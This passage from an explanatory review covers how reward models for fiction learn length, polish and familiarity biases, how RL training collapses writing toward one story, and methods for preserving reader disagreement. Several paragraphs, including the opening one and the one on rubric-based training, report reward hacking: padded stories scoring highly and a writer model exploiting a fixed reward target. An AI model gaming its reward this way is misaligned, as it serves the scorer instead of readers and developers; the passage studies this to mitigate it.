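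*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model that scored some padded stories above more focused ones for the same prompt. Longer stories have more room for characters and plot, but some of these ran past 2,000 words by repeating the same kind of confrontation with a new villain. Others continued past their natural ending with epilogues that added no new conflict. The paper's penalties target faults in stories the model had scored highly, and several concern length. Another penalty, unrelated to length, covers stories that build a whole society as a transparent metaphor for one emotional lesson.

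Correcting for length can go too far. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) changed how much weight different preference pairs had in training a general-purpose reward model, then tested whether the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones. The correct answer was more elaborately presented than the wrong one in the easy pairs and plainer in the hard pairs. The ordinary reward model scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 42.0% on the hard ones, so presentation often mattered more than correctness. Adjusting the weights by length alone raised the hard score to 72.0% but lowered the easy score to 46.3%. The length-adjusted model had largely replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

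The evidence that reward models prefer polish is weaker. *StoryAlign* used scores from language models to find the quality on which the best story in each set stood out most, then grouped the sets by that quality. GPT-4o picked the best story in 73% of the fluency sets and 64% of the creativity sets, and ArmoRM did so in 56% and 49%. The paper suggests that models are more sensitive to fluent prose than to deeper qualities. But some models did better on creativity, including InternLM2-20B, which scored 17% on the fluency sets and 25% on the creativity sets.

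Readers' choices can also correlate with a surface feature that isn't what they liked. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by their paired base models. Across 60 pairs, readers were more likely to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter than the base model's (a correlation of −0.59). The association came mostly from 40 pairs by GPT models, in which the reasoning model's sentences were up to 15 words shorter on average. In the 20 pairs by DeepSeek models, sentence length hardly differed and there was no clear trend. Readers may have liked shorter sentences or something else about the GPT reasoning models' stories. In either case, a reward model trained on these preferences could learn to reward short sentences.

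The first attempt at StoryReward had a similar problem. A reward model trained to prefer human-written stories to machine-written ones chose the designated story in fewer than 30% of StoryRMB's sets, barely better than guessing. The StoryReward paper suggests that it may have learned superficial differences in language instead of judging the stories. The training data then switched to the guided continuations described earlier, where a machine wrote both texts in each pair. The better StoryReward model still chose stories with more very short and very long sentences than the stories designated as best. Human writers tend to vary their sentences in this way, so the cue probably worked well on the training pairs, even though a dull story can also have varied sentences.

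## What happens to the writing when a model is trained on this reward?

A reward model only scores stories, so its effect on the writing depends on how strongly developers train the writer model to raise that score and on how that model wrote beforehand. Even when readers are almost evenly divided between two stories, the trained model can, in theory, end up writing one of them almost every time.

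### From divided readers to one story

As described earlier, training maximises the average of a story's score r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the trained model's probability of writing story y for request x, π₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one story to another can't raise this average, so a little extra probability must bring the same gain for every story. Differentiating the average with respect to π(y | x) gives that gain as r − β log(π/π₀) − β. Setting it equal to one constant for all stories and rearranging gives

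π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a similar proof and adds that there is only one such solution. Because the formula depends on r divided by β, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The three stories from the section on pooled labels had fitted rewards of 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. In that example, 55% of readers rank the stories A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. If the starting model is equally likely to write each story, the formula gives these results:

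| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| β = 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| β = 0.5 | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | About 1 in 4 million |

At β = 0.1, the model writes A about once in 200 requests, although 55% of readers prefer A to B. If one of those readers asks for five stories, the starting model has an 87% chance of writing A at least once. After training, the chance is 76% at β = 0.5 and about 2.5% at β = 0.1.

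Developers can get much the same result without changing the writer model, by having the reward model pick the best of several stories. In one test in *StoryAlign*, reward models picked from 16. If the starting model wrote 16 stories, each equally likely to be A, B or C, at least one would almost always be B, so the reward model would pick B 99.8% of the time.

B comes first because the fitted score follows the Borda count. But training magnifies small leads even when the score follows the majority. If there are only two stories and the model is equally likely to write either before training, the formula raises the readers' odds to the power 1/β to get the trained model's odds. At β = 0.1, for example, a 55–45 split among readers, or odds of about 1.22 to 1, becomes odds of about 7.4 to 1.

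| Readers who prefer the more popular story | How often the model writes it, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 65% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | Over 99.99% |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, without the penalty, a model maximises its reward by writing only the highest-scoring story. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a 51–49 split among raters is enough for the model to ignore the minority completely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single story to the goal of maximising average reward, and the penalty counteracts that pressure without removing its cause.

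*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because every text the starting model could write keeps some chance of appearing. Every such text does keep some chance, but story C's is only 1 in 4 million at β = 0.1, which no reader could distinguish from zero.

A perfect reward model wouldn't solve this problem, as Xiao and colleagues stress. They want the model to write each story in proportion to its appeal, as it does at β = 1 when the starting chances are equal. But at β = 1 the model writes C 12% of the time, although every reader in the example prefers B.

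The result also depends on the starting model's habits. If it wrote A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, training at β = 0.5 would leave A at 86%, while training at β = 0.1 would raise B to 92%. The same reward model can leave an old habit mostly intact or replace it, depending on β.

These figures describe ideal solutions, which real training only approaches. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early can reduce the effect but doesn't change the training objective.

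### When raters lean towards familiar text

Models could also become repetitive because of a taste that raters share. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people slightly favour familiar text, because they tend to like what they have met before and what they can read easily. The paper measures a text's familiarity by the probability that a model gives it before any training on preferences. That model has learned to predict a vast amount of writing, so it gives conventional sentences a higher probability than unusual ones.

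Their derivation starts by splitting the reward into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is the text's real quality, α is the strength of the lean towards familiar text, and ε depends only on the request, so it cancels out when the model chooses between answers. Putting this reward into the solution above turns the familiarity term into an extra power of π₀:

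π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several texts are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on π₀^γ. Whenever α is above zero, γ is above 1, and training shifts probability toward the texts that were already most likely.

Suppose a starting model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, they become 92%, 7% and 1%. The first joke gains even if no rater thinks it is funnier or better written, because raters tend to prefer familiar text and training magnifies that preference.

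Collecting more labels won't remove a bias that most raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about preference data in general, noting that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias.

*Verbalized Sampling* measured raters' lean toward familiar answers using HelpSteer, an earlier collection in the same series as HelpSteer2. HelpSteer's raters marked chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper tested whether raters found the more familiar answer more helpful in 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness mark. Familiarity scores from two large models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, gave estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65.

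An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness mark (odds of about 1.4 or 1.5 to 1), compared with about 41% for an answer one standard deviation less familiar.

The figure of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole text and the measurement used the average per token (a word or part of a word). The odds are a safer guide. If a starting model wrote two equally good kinds of story equally often, and one was more familiar by one standard deviation, training at β = 0.1 would turn raters' odds of 1.42 to 1 for preferring the familiar kind into odds of about 33 to 1 that the model writes it. A modest preference for familiar text could have a large effect, if raters of fiction have one.

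The evidence that raters prefer familiar writing is indirect. HelpSteer contains general requests, where a conventional answer is often what the user wants. The answers were matched on correctness but not on clarity, so some of the familiar ones may have been better written. Length could also contribute. Raters often prefer longer answers, and these can look more familiar on average because later words in a text are usually easier to predict than the opening. The published regression doesn't adjust for length.

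In a second test on four preference collections, five models without preference training gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This test didn't hold quality constant, and GPT-4 had labelled one of the collections. On the summary comparisons, which people had labelled, the range was only 52% to 56%.

Readers of fiction may also like familiar sentences and unfamiliar plots. The more popular Reddit stories that Fein and colleagues examined often had an unexpected twist. A single measure of how predictable the words are can't separate the familiarity of the sentences from that of the plot.

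*Verbalized Sampling* also tests a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. The table shows the average results for several models on a diversity scale where 0 means identical answers and 100 means unrelated ones.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 11 | 22 | 30 |
| Five texts in a list | 18 | 30 | 59 |
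| Five texts with probabilities | 22 | 35 | 63 |

Quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by one to three points out of 100 when users asked for probabilities. The trained models could evidently still write more varied texts than they produced by default. For jokes, however, most of the gain in variety came from asking for a list. The result doesn't show that raters' tastes made the writing so similar, since the request could increase variety whatever had caused the model to repeat the same joke.

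### How similar are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues, who collected the ratings of chatbot answers discussed in the previous section, also measured repetition. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and calculated how similar these were.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of the scores still exceeded 0.8.

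Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

Comparing with random pairs exaggerates the problem, because those pairs mostly answer different requests. Any two descriptions of the same phone case will have a lot in common, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs only help readers interpret the scale. Answers from 50 people to each request would be a better comparison.

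Jiang and colleagues don't identify the cause of the sameness, which could come from the text that models first learn from, later training, memorisation or other sources. They suggest that models from different companies may resemble one another because they learned from shared data or from text that other models wrote. Companies whose raters have similar tastes might also train similar models, but the study has no data on the labels used to train each model.

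### Do readers prefer the trained model's stories?

*Rewarding Creativity* trained a 72-billion-parameter writer model on a reward learned partly from screenwriters' labels. The paper reports that the model's stories were significantly better overall than those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model.

Language models, as well as screenwriters' tastes, influenced that reward. The reward model first learned to explain its choices from Gemini, using only the roughly 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs where Gemini agreed with the screenwriter whichever story came first. The next stage used the remaining human labels and the pairs mentioned earlier, on which several language models agreed. Requiring agreement removes close calls, which probably include many of the pairs on which readers' tastes differ.

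A high win rate can't show whether a writer model has become repetitive, because each comparison includes only one of its stories. A model could win every comparison with slight variations on a single plot.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, readers chose the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. The reward came from a frozen copy of the starting model, which compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, the team added a new criterion and gave it half the weight, to keep the writer model from exploiting a fixed target. The paper also checked for a loss of variety and found that the trained model kept 93% of its original entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next word. A model trained on a fixed rubric kept 73%, and its reward rose steadily while its win rate showed no consistent improvement.

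These results show that training can improve stories without a large loss of entropy, but the reward didn't come from pooled human labels. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of variety, since a model can use many different words to tell the same story.

Gurung and Lapata trained a model without preference labels. The model wrote a plan for a novel's next chapter and earned a reward if the plan made the novelist's real chapter easier for a second model to predict. Readers preferred the resulting chapters on almost every criterion, especially in science fiction and fantasy. This reward favours a different plan for each book, so it doesn't push every chapter towards one compromise between readers.

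Other projects have made variety an explicit goal. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods from 2025 that keep good but rare answers in the training data, give more weight to unique ones, or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

### Which part of training narrows the writing?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured both the quality and the variety of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote 16 answers per request on 15 tasks, including stories for prompts from the Reddit forum.

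The base model, which had only learned to predict text, wrote the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories per prompt. Two fully trained versions, called Think and Instruct, wrote about 2.6. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

The Think version's wording became more varied, but its stories became more similar in meaning. Its score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who checked only vocabulary would have concluded that training had made the stories more diverse.

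Training on preferences accounts for only part of the loss of variety. Before that stage, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |

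Think was trained to imitate the answers of only two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. Instruct's imitation training started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, and typically restored 40% of that loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds that imitation can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data.

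Pooled human labels can't be the main cause here, because the developers built most of the preference pairs from outputs of stronger and weaker models. For Instruct, they also added pairs judged by GPT models. The final stage rewarded answers that a program could check, which gives the model no direct reason to prefer one kind of story.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* gives similar evidence from two other model families. Compared with stories OLMo-2 wrote before imitation training, its stories were 9% easier for an outside model to predict after imitation training and 7% easier after preference training. For Zephyr, the figures were 25% and 24%. By this measure, nearly all the change came before preference training. Preference training did have some effect, because each family's final model could predict the stories written after it more easily than those written before.

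The three-story example also shows that output becomes uniform because training maximises the score, not because the labels are pooled. Suppose a developer used labels from a single reader who always ranks the stories A, B, C. Nothing in those labels would limit A's lead, so the model would write A almost every time, even with a fairly strong penalty. Pooling labels from readers who disagree affects which story wins, but it also keeps the scores closer together and so preserves some variety.

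To separate the effects of pooling labels from those of maximising the reward, researchers could train copies of one model on the same story pairs and change only the labels. One copy would learn from pooled labels and each of the others from a single rater's labels, with all the rewards put on the same scale. If every copy became equally repetitive but different raters' copies favoured different stories, maximising the reward would explain the repetition, and pooling would explain why readers with different tastes all receive the same story.

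## How can a reward model keep the disagreement?

A single score fitted to pooled labels is a compromise between readers, and training a writer model on it narrows the writing further. Developers can avoid some of this by changing which labels they keep, what the reward model outputs, or whether it receives information about the reader. Methods that keep more of the disagreement generally need more information about individual raters.

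### Dropping disputed pairs

The simplest method is to keep only the pairs on which raters agree. This requires several labels per pair and yields cleaner data, because raters are seldom all inattentive on the same pair. HelpSteer3-Preference filtered its data in roughly this way.

Filtering also exaggerates the preferences in the pairs that remain. Suppose three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. If a share m of readers prefers story A, all three raters choose A with probability m³ and all three choose B with probability (1 − m)³. Filtering therefore cubes the odds in favour of A, which triples the gap between the two stories' fitted scores.

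| Readers who prefer A | Pairs that survive | Surviving labels that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 26% | 65% |
| 65% | 32% | 86% |
| 73% | 41% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

The reward model therefore learns a 95 to 5 split for a pair that splits readers 73 to 27. Tripling every lead has the same effect on the ideal writer model as cutting the penalty strength β to a third, so filtering makes its writing more repetitive even on the pairs that remain.

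Filtering out disputed pairs also leaves the reward model with fewer labels to learn from, though it still has to score the kinds of stories raters disagreed about. Gooding and Mansoor's experiment with summaries suggests that training data works better when it includes a range of agreement levels. Filtering would probably do more harm with fiction, because raters disagree about a larger share of the pairs.

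*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes weighting each preference label instead of discarding any. This wastes less data, but the result is still a single score, and a low weight can reduce a minority's influence almost as much as deleting its labels.

### Training on the share of raters

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each text. If 13 of 20 raters choose story A, the label is 0.65, where a majority vote would record a plain win. With p for this share and g for A's lead in score, the loss becomes

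loss = −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(g))

and is smallest when σ(g) = p. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends soft labels where the right answer is subjective, and notes that they have improved predictions in several settings.

Soft labels help developers who would otherwise take a majority vote or drop the pair. A developer who already trains on every label individually gains almost nothing by combining them into a share, because the loss above is the average of the ordinary losses for the 20 separate labels. Soft labels also don't change the Borda ranking, since the reward model still gives each text one score.

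A small panel gives an imprecise estimate of the share of readers who prefer one text. If 65% of readers prefer A, the share among three raters has a standard error of 28 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for 25 raters. Errors on individual pairs partly cancel when the reward model learns from many similar pairs, so a developer with a fixed budget may do as well with one label on each of many pairs as with several labels on each of fewer pairs.

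*Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a way to learn probabilities from single labels. A language model compares two texts and outputs a probability p that the second is better. Its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater chose the second text and 0 otherwise. If 65% of readers would choose the second text, an answer of 0.65 gets an average reward of 0.77, while an answer of 1 gets 0.65. The model therefore does best by estimating how readers would split, even though it is trained on only one rater's choice per pair.

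Soft labels can't distinguish raters who are indifferent between two texts from raters who are divided over them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving the two texts' scores closer together.

### Giving each text a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions of distributional preference learning, in which a reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each text.

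The mean-and-variance version gives each text a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The categorical version instead fixes a row of evenly spaced scores and predicts the probability that a text deserves each one. The chance that A wins is the total probability of all combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This version can represent a story that readers either love or hate, with high probability at both ends and little in the middle. Both versions learn by making the observed labels as probable as possible, and neither needs to know who gave which label.

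A reward model can learn the spread of a story's scores from pairwise comparisons because a divisive story has different win rates against a range of rivals than a less divisive story with the same mean. The table compares two stories with a mean of 1, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 3. Every rival has a standard deviation of 1.

| Rival's mean score | Ordinary story wins | Divisive story wins |
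|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 83% |
| 0 | 76% | 62% |
| 2 | 24% | 38% |

The divisive story loses more often to weak rivals and beats strong ones more often. An editor could use a large spread to find stories worth showing to different audiences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on the chatbot labels described earlier, which mixed instructions to prefer helpful answers with instructions to prefer harmless ones. They calculated how much of the variation in scores the texts explained. In the mean-and-variance version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets. Both versions detected the conflict, since the share was lowest for the mixture, but their figures differ so much that they are mainly useful for comparisons within one version.

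The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that do badly under either instruction. In the categorical version, the harmful answer then scored higher in 13% of pairs, down from 32%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. For fiction, the same rule would favour stories that nobody hates. A developer looking for stories that some readers love would use a high percentile instead. In the table, the ordinary story's 90th percentile is 2.3 and the divisive story's is 4.8.

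Fang and colleagues show that comparisons don't determine the scale of these means and standard deviations. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Raters compare only texts written for the same request, so the scale could even differ between requests.

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels to each text, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose the thresholds for these labels are scores of 0 and 1, and half of readers call each of two stories excellent. If 84% find the first story acceptable, its mean score and standard deviation are both about 1. If only 60% find the second acceptable, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is about 4. They report consistent improvements on four preference collections, though none specialises in creative writing. They took the extra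 labels from other reward models and language-model judges. Readers' own verdicts would suit the theory better, because it depends on the share of readers who would place a text above each threshold.

The spread also includes raters' momentary wavering as well as their lasting tastes, and it can miss division entirely. In the population described earlier, half of readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so the labels give the model no basis for assigning B a smaller spread than A or C.

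Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, that a separate distribution for each text doesn't show whether the same people like both texts. Suppose half of readers love each of two stories. The distributions are the same whether one half loves both stories or each half loves a different one, but an anthology of the two gives every reader a story they love only if the halves are different. If the same readers love both, the other half get nothing they love.

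### Several reward functions from anonymous labels

A set of complete reward functions can keep these connections between texts. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set in which the weighted share of functions that score text A above text B matches the share of raters who prefer A. The method needs soft labels but no rater identities.

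In the earlier three-story example, 55% of readers rank the stories A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. The best single score gets all three pairs wrong, but two functions, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, get all three exactly right.

A developer can train a separate writer model on each function and, for each request, pick one at random in proportion to the weights. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest this for story creation. In the example, the system would write A 55% of the time, B 45% and C almost never, even with very strong optimisation. A reader who asks for five stories would have a 93% chance of seeing both A and B. A single writer model trained at β = 0.1 would write B almost every time.

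Finding a perfect set is computationally hard, but the researchers prove that a small one can come close. They build it in steps, training each new reward function on the current set's errors. Their sets matched raters' splits better than the best possible single ranking. A single ranking is a weak baseline, however, because it treats every pair as unanimous, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can predict a split such as 55–45.

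Anonymous labels may also fit several populations equally well, so the functions may not correspond to real groups of readers. Choosing at random doesn't match stories to readers either, so in the example a reader would get their favourite story only about half the time.

### Inferring a reader's taste from a few choices

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) argues for identifying the reader before choosing a text. If a system must choose between two texts without knowing who will read them, it can do no better than pick the more popular one. Once it knows the reader, it can pick the popular text for readers who like it and the other text for everyone else. With perfect knowledge of readers' tastes, the second approach is never worse on average. For stories A and B in the example, it raises the share of satisfied readers from 55% to 100%.

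Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, estimates taste from a few comparisons. It represents each reader by a short list of numbers, z, that nobody observes directly. The method has five steps:

1. A reader compares a few pairs of texts. The system must know that these choices came from one person, but it needs no name, age or other personal details.
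2. A language model converts each text, together with its request, into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. A network called the encoder combines the reader's choices into a bell curve for each number in z. The curves are wide when the choices say little about the reader's taste.
4. The system draws a z from these curves and passes it, with a new text, to the reward model, which returns r(text, z). The same story can therefore get different scores for different readers.
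5. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together so that the scores predict the reader's choices.

The loss for one choice is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z) ) + λ · KL

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with z added. KL measures how much the reader's curves differ from a standard bell curve. λ sets the size of this penalty, which makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a few answers.

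Comparisons don't fix the scale of each reader's scores, so one reader's scores could range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100. Poddar and colleagues therefore also tried replacing a text's raw score with the average predicted chance that the reader would prefer it to another text. This amounts to a separate Borda count for each reader.

The table shows how often three kinds of reward model, all built on the small language model GPT-2, predicted a simulated reader's choice.

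| Simulated readers | Pooled | Mean and spread | With z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who rank the middle two of four pets in opposite orders, disputed pairs only | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two who value either helpfulness or honesty | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Four who each value a different quality | 53% | 53% | 61% |

For the second and third rows, the system received between two and eight of each reader's earlier choices. The improvement looks large partly because the researchers removed pairs on which all the simulated readers agreed. If readers disagreed on 40% of ordinary pairs and z helped only on those, a 25-point improvement on those pairs would average out to 10 points across all pairs. The texts were chatbot answers, not fiction. The only writer-like systems that Poddar and colleagues trained to respond to z performed simulated robot tasks.

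Real readers are also less consistent than simulated ones. Poddar and colleagues reversed 25% of the answers the encoder received about each reader, and their method still beat the pooled model, although the training labels contained no such errors. A 25% error rate is plausible for fiction. Ratings of voices and abstract art gave the earlier estimate that people repeat a choice 66% to 75% of the time, which is what would happen if they contradicted their usual preference on 15% to 22% of pairs.

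The main objection is that the reward model may learn to ignore z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in several experiments. Early in training, z is unreliable, while the text alone already predicts many choices. The penalty also falls to zero if the encoder gives everyone the same z. A reward model that ignores z is an ordinary pooled one, although it still appears to be personal.

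Kim and Kim detect collapse by reversing all of a reader's choices. A working encoder should give the reversed choices a different z, but a collapsed one gives both sets the same z. To fix this, they add a loss term that pushes the two z values towards opposites. *VISTA* (2026), which predicts people's survey answers, uses the same term and also measures how much worse its predictions become when z values are shuffled between users. Anyone who applies the method to fiction should also run this shuffling test, because a model could reach high accuracy by learning only the tastes that readers share.

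### A reward model for each reader

A developer with enough labels can train a separate reward model for every reader. Marco and colleagues did this on a small scale by fitting one program per rater to 17 features of stories. A less demanding option is to train one shared model with an added code for each reader. The model then learns common preferences from everyone's labels and individual preferences from each reader's own.

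How much a personal model can gain over a pooled one depends on how consistent readers are. The accuracy limits in the section on trained reward models also apply to a single reader, if agreement between readers is replaced by the rate at which that reader repeats their own choices. If two readers agree on 60% of story pairs, the best pooled model is right 60% to 72% of the time. If a reader repeats 66% of their choices, as estimated for voices, the best personal model is right 66% to 78% of the time. At 75%, as for abstract art, the range is 75% to 85%. Comparing the two models' lower limits, and then their upper limits, gives a maximum gain of about 6 to 15 points.

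Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of personalizing reward models on three datasets in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. Training a separate model for each reader was a strong baseline, and a shared model with a code for each reader beat it by up to 6%. When simulated readers disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. But for five real raters of summaries, nearly all the methods performed about as well as a pooled model. Each of those raters agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so there was little to gain from personalization.

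*Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports one of the few tests on stories with real readers. Its model, PerSE, predicts a person's next judgement from a few of their past ones. It was trained on one set of readers' judgements and tested on other readers. Given one earlier comparison by a reader, PerSE was right 60% of the time about which of two machine-written plots that reader would choose, averaged over five questions about qualities such as surprise and the ending. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time with the same information.

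The difference between PerSE and GPT-4 doesn't show that PerSE learned individual tastes. PerSE had trained on thousands of human judgements of similar plots and GPT-4 had not, so the difference could come from learning what readers in general like. A pooled model trained on the same judgements would be a fairer comparison. Each question also had only 15 to 18 test readers.

PerSE also predicted reviewers' film ratings from plot summaries and three of each reviewer's past reviews. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual ratings, but predicting each reviewer's average past rating gave 0.30. Much of PerSE's correlation may therefore have come from how generous each reviewer was rather than from their taste, and a reviewer's generosity doesn't help predict which of two stories they would prefer.

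The simplest personal model for jokes converts each word a person finds funny into a list of numbers, then averages the lists to represent that person's sense of humour. *Jokes Aside* (2026) attributes this idea to 2019 work by Gultchin and colleagues, who used the average to predict which new words the person would find funny. This could work badly for someone with two unrelated tastes, because the average may fall between them.

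Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could predict which of two punchlines GPT-4o would choose. They used 147 test items on which the two models consistently disagreed. Claude was right 26% of the time when told only that GPT-4o was the judge, 73% when it also saw examples of GPT-4o's choices, and 82% when the examples included reasons.

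These results probably overstate how well a few examples convey a sense of humour. The examples, like the test items, were ones on which the models disagreed, so Claude could have scored 100% by always choosing the punchline it found less funny. The experiment also used only 32 punchlines, so Claude could have learned which ones GPT-4o liked without learning why.

The table sets these tests beside two from earlier sections that used real readers.

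| Test | Texts | Readers | Known about each reader | Without personal taste | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerSE | Machine-written plots | Real | One comparison | 53% (untrained GPT-4) | 60% |
| Chung and colleagues | Literary passages | Real | Their own choices | 68% (predicting the majority's choice) | 76% |
| Analytis and colleagues | Jokes | Real | Ratings of other jokes | Group average | Better after about 15 ratings |
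| Winter and Lakhany | Punchlines | GPT-4o | Past choices with reasons | 26% | 82% |
| Poddar and colleagues | Chatbot answers | Two simulated | Two to eight comparisons | 50% | 75% |
| Dong, Hu and colleagues | Summaries | Five real | Large sets of labels | About the same | About the same |

The joke ratings are the most convincing evidence for real readers, because the similarity method and the group average drew on the same people's ratings. Synthetic readers can mislead because a method can recover a simple, consistent taste from few examples. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for example, uses a language model that plays a literary magazine editor who values restraint and dislikes melodrama, with instructions to apply these criteria consistently.

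### Texts that no group would reject

A developer who can't identify the reader may prefer a story that every group finds acceptable. Choosing one requires estimating each group's taste. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues estimate these tastes from anonymous labels by looking for Pareto-optimal reward functions, which can't satisfy one more preference label without violating another.

One method starts with many random reward functions and shuffles the labels. It keeps the functions that agree with the first label, tests those on the second, and so on, skipping any label that none of the remaining functions agree with. The last function left joins the next generation, and the process repeats with a new shuffle. Small random changes to the selected functions provide new candidates. Early labels eliminate any function that conflicts with them, so different shuffles favour different groups of raters.

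Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, each group's best solution is Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal solution isn't always some group's best, so the method can also produce tastes that no reader has. In the three-story example, suppose all six possible rankings are among the candidates and raters compare every pair equally often. About a third of shuffles would select a ranking that no reader holds. About 8% would select C, A, B, although every reader prefers B to C. Knowing which labels came from the same rater would prevent this.

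A developer with a set of reward functions can choose the text whose lowest score is highest. If a first choice is worth 1, a second ½ and a last 0, story B's lowest score is ½ and the other two stories' is 0, so the rule picks B, the same compromise that pooled labels produce. The reward model keeps the disagreement, but the writing doesn't reflect it. The rule also lets a very small group veto a story that everyone else loves. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show that developers can drop the most extreme functions from a set without much loss of accuracy, which limits vetoes but may exclude readers with unusual tastes.

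The published tests of the Pareto method cover robot control, simple games and harmful chatbot answers. The method makes most sense where a bad result does real damage. It makes less sense for creative writing, because a reader who dislikes a story can usually stop reading.

### Costs and risks of learning individual tastes

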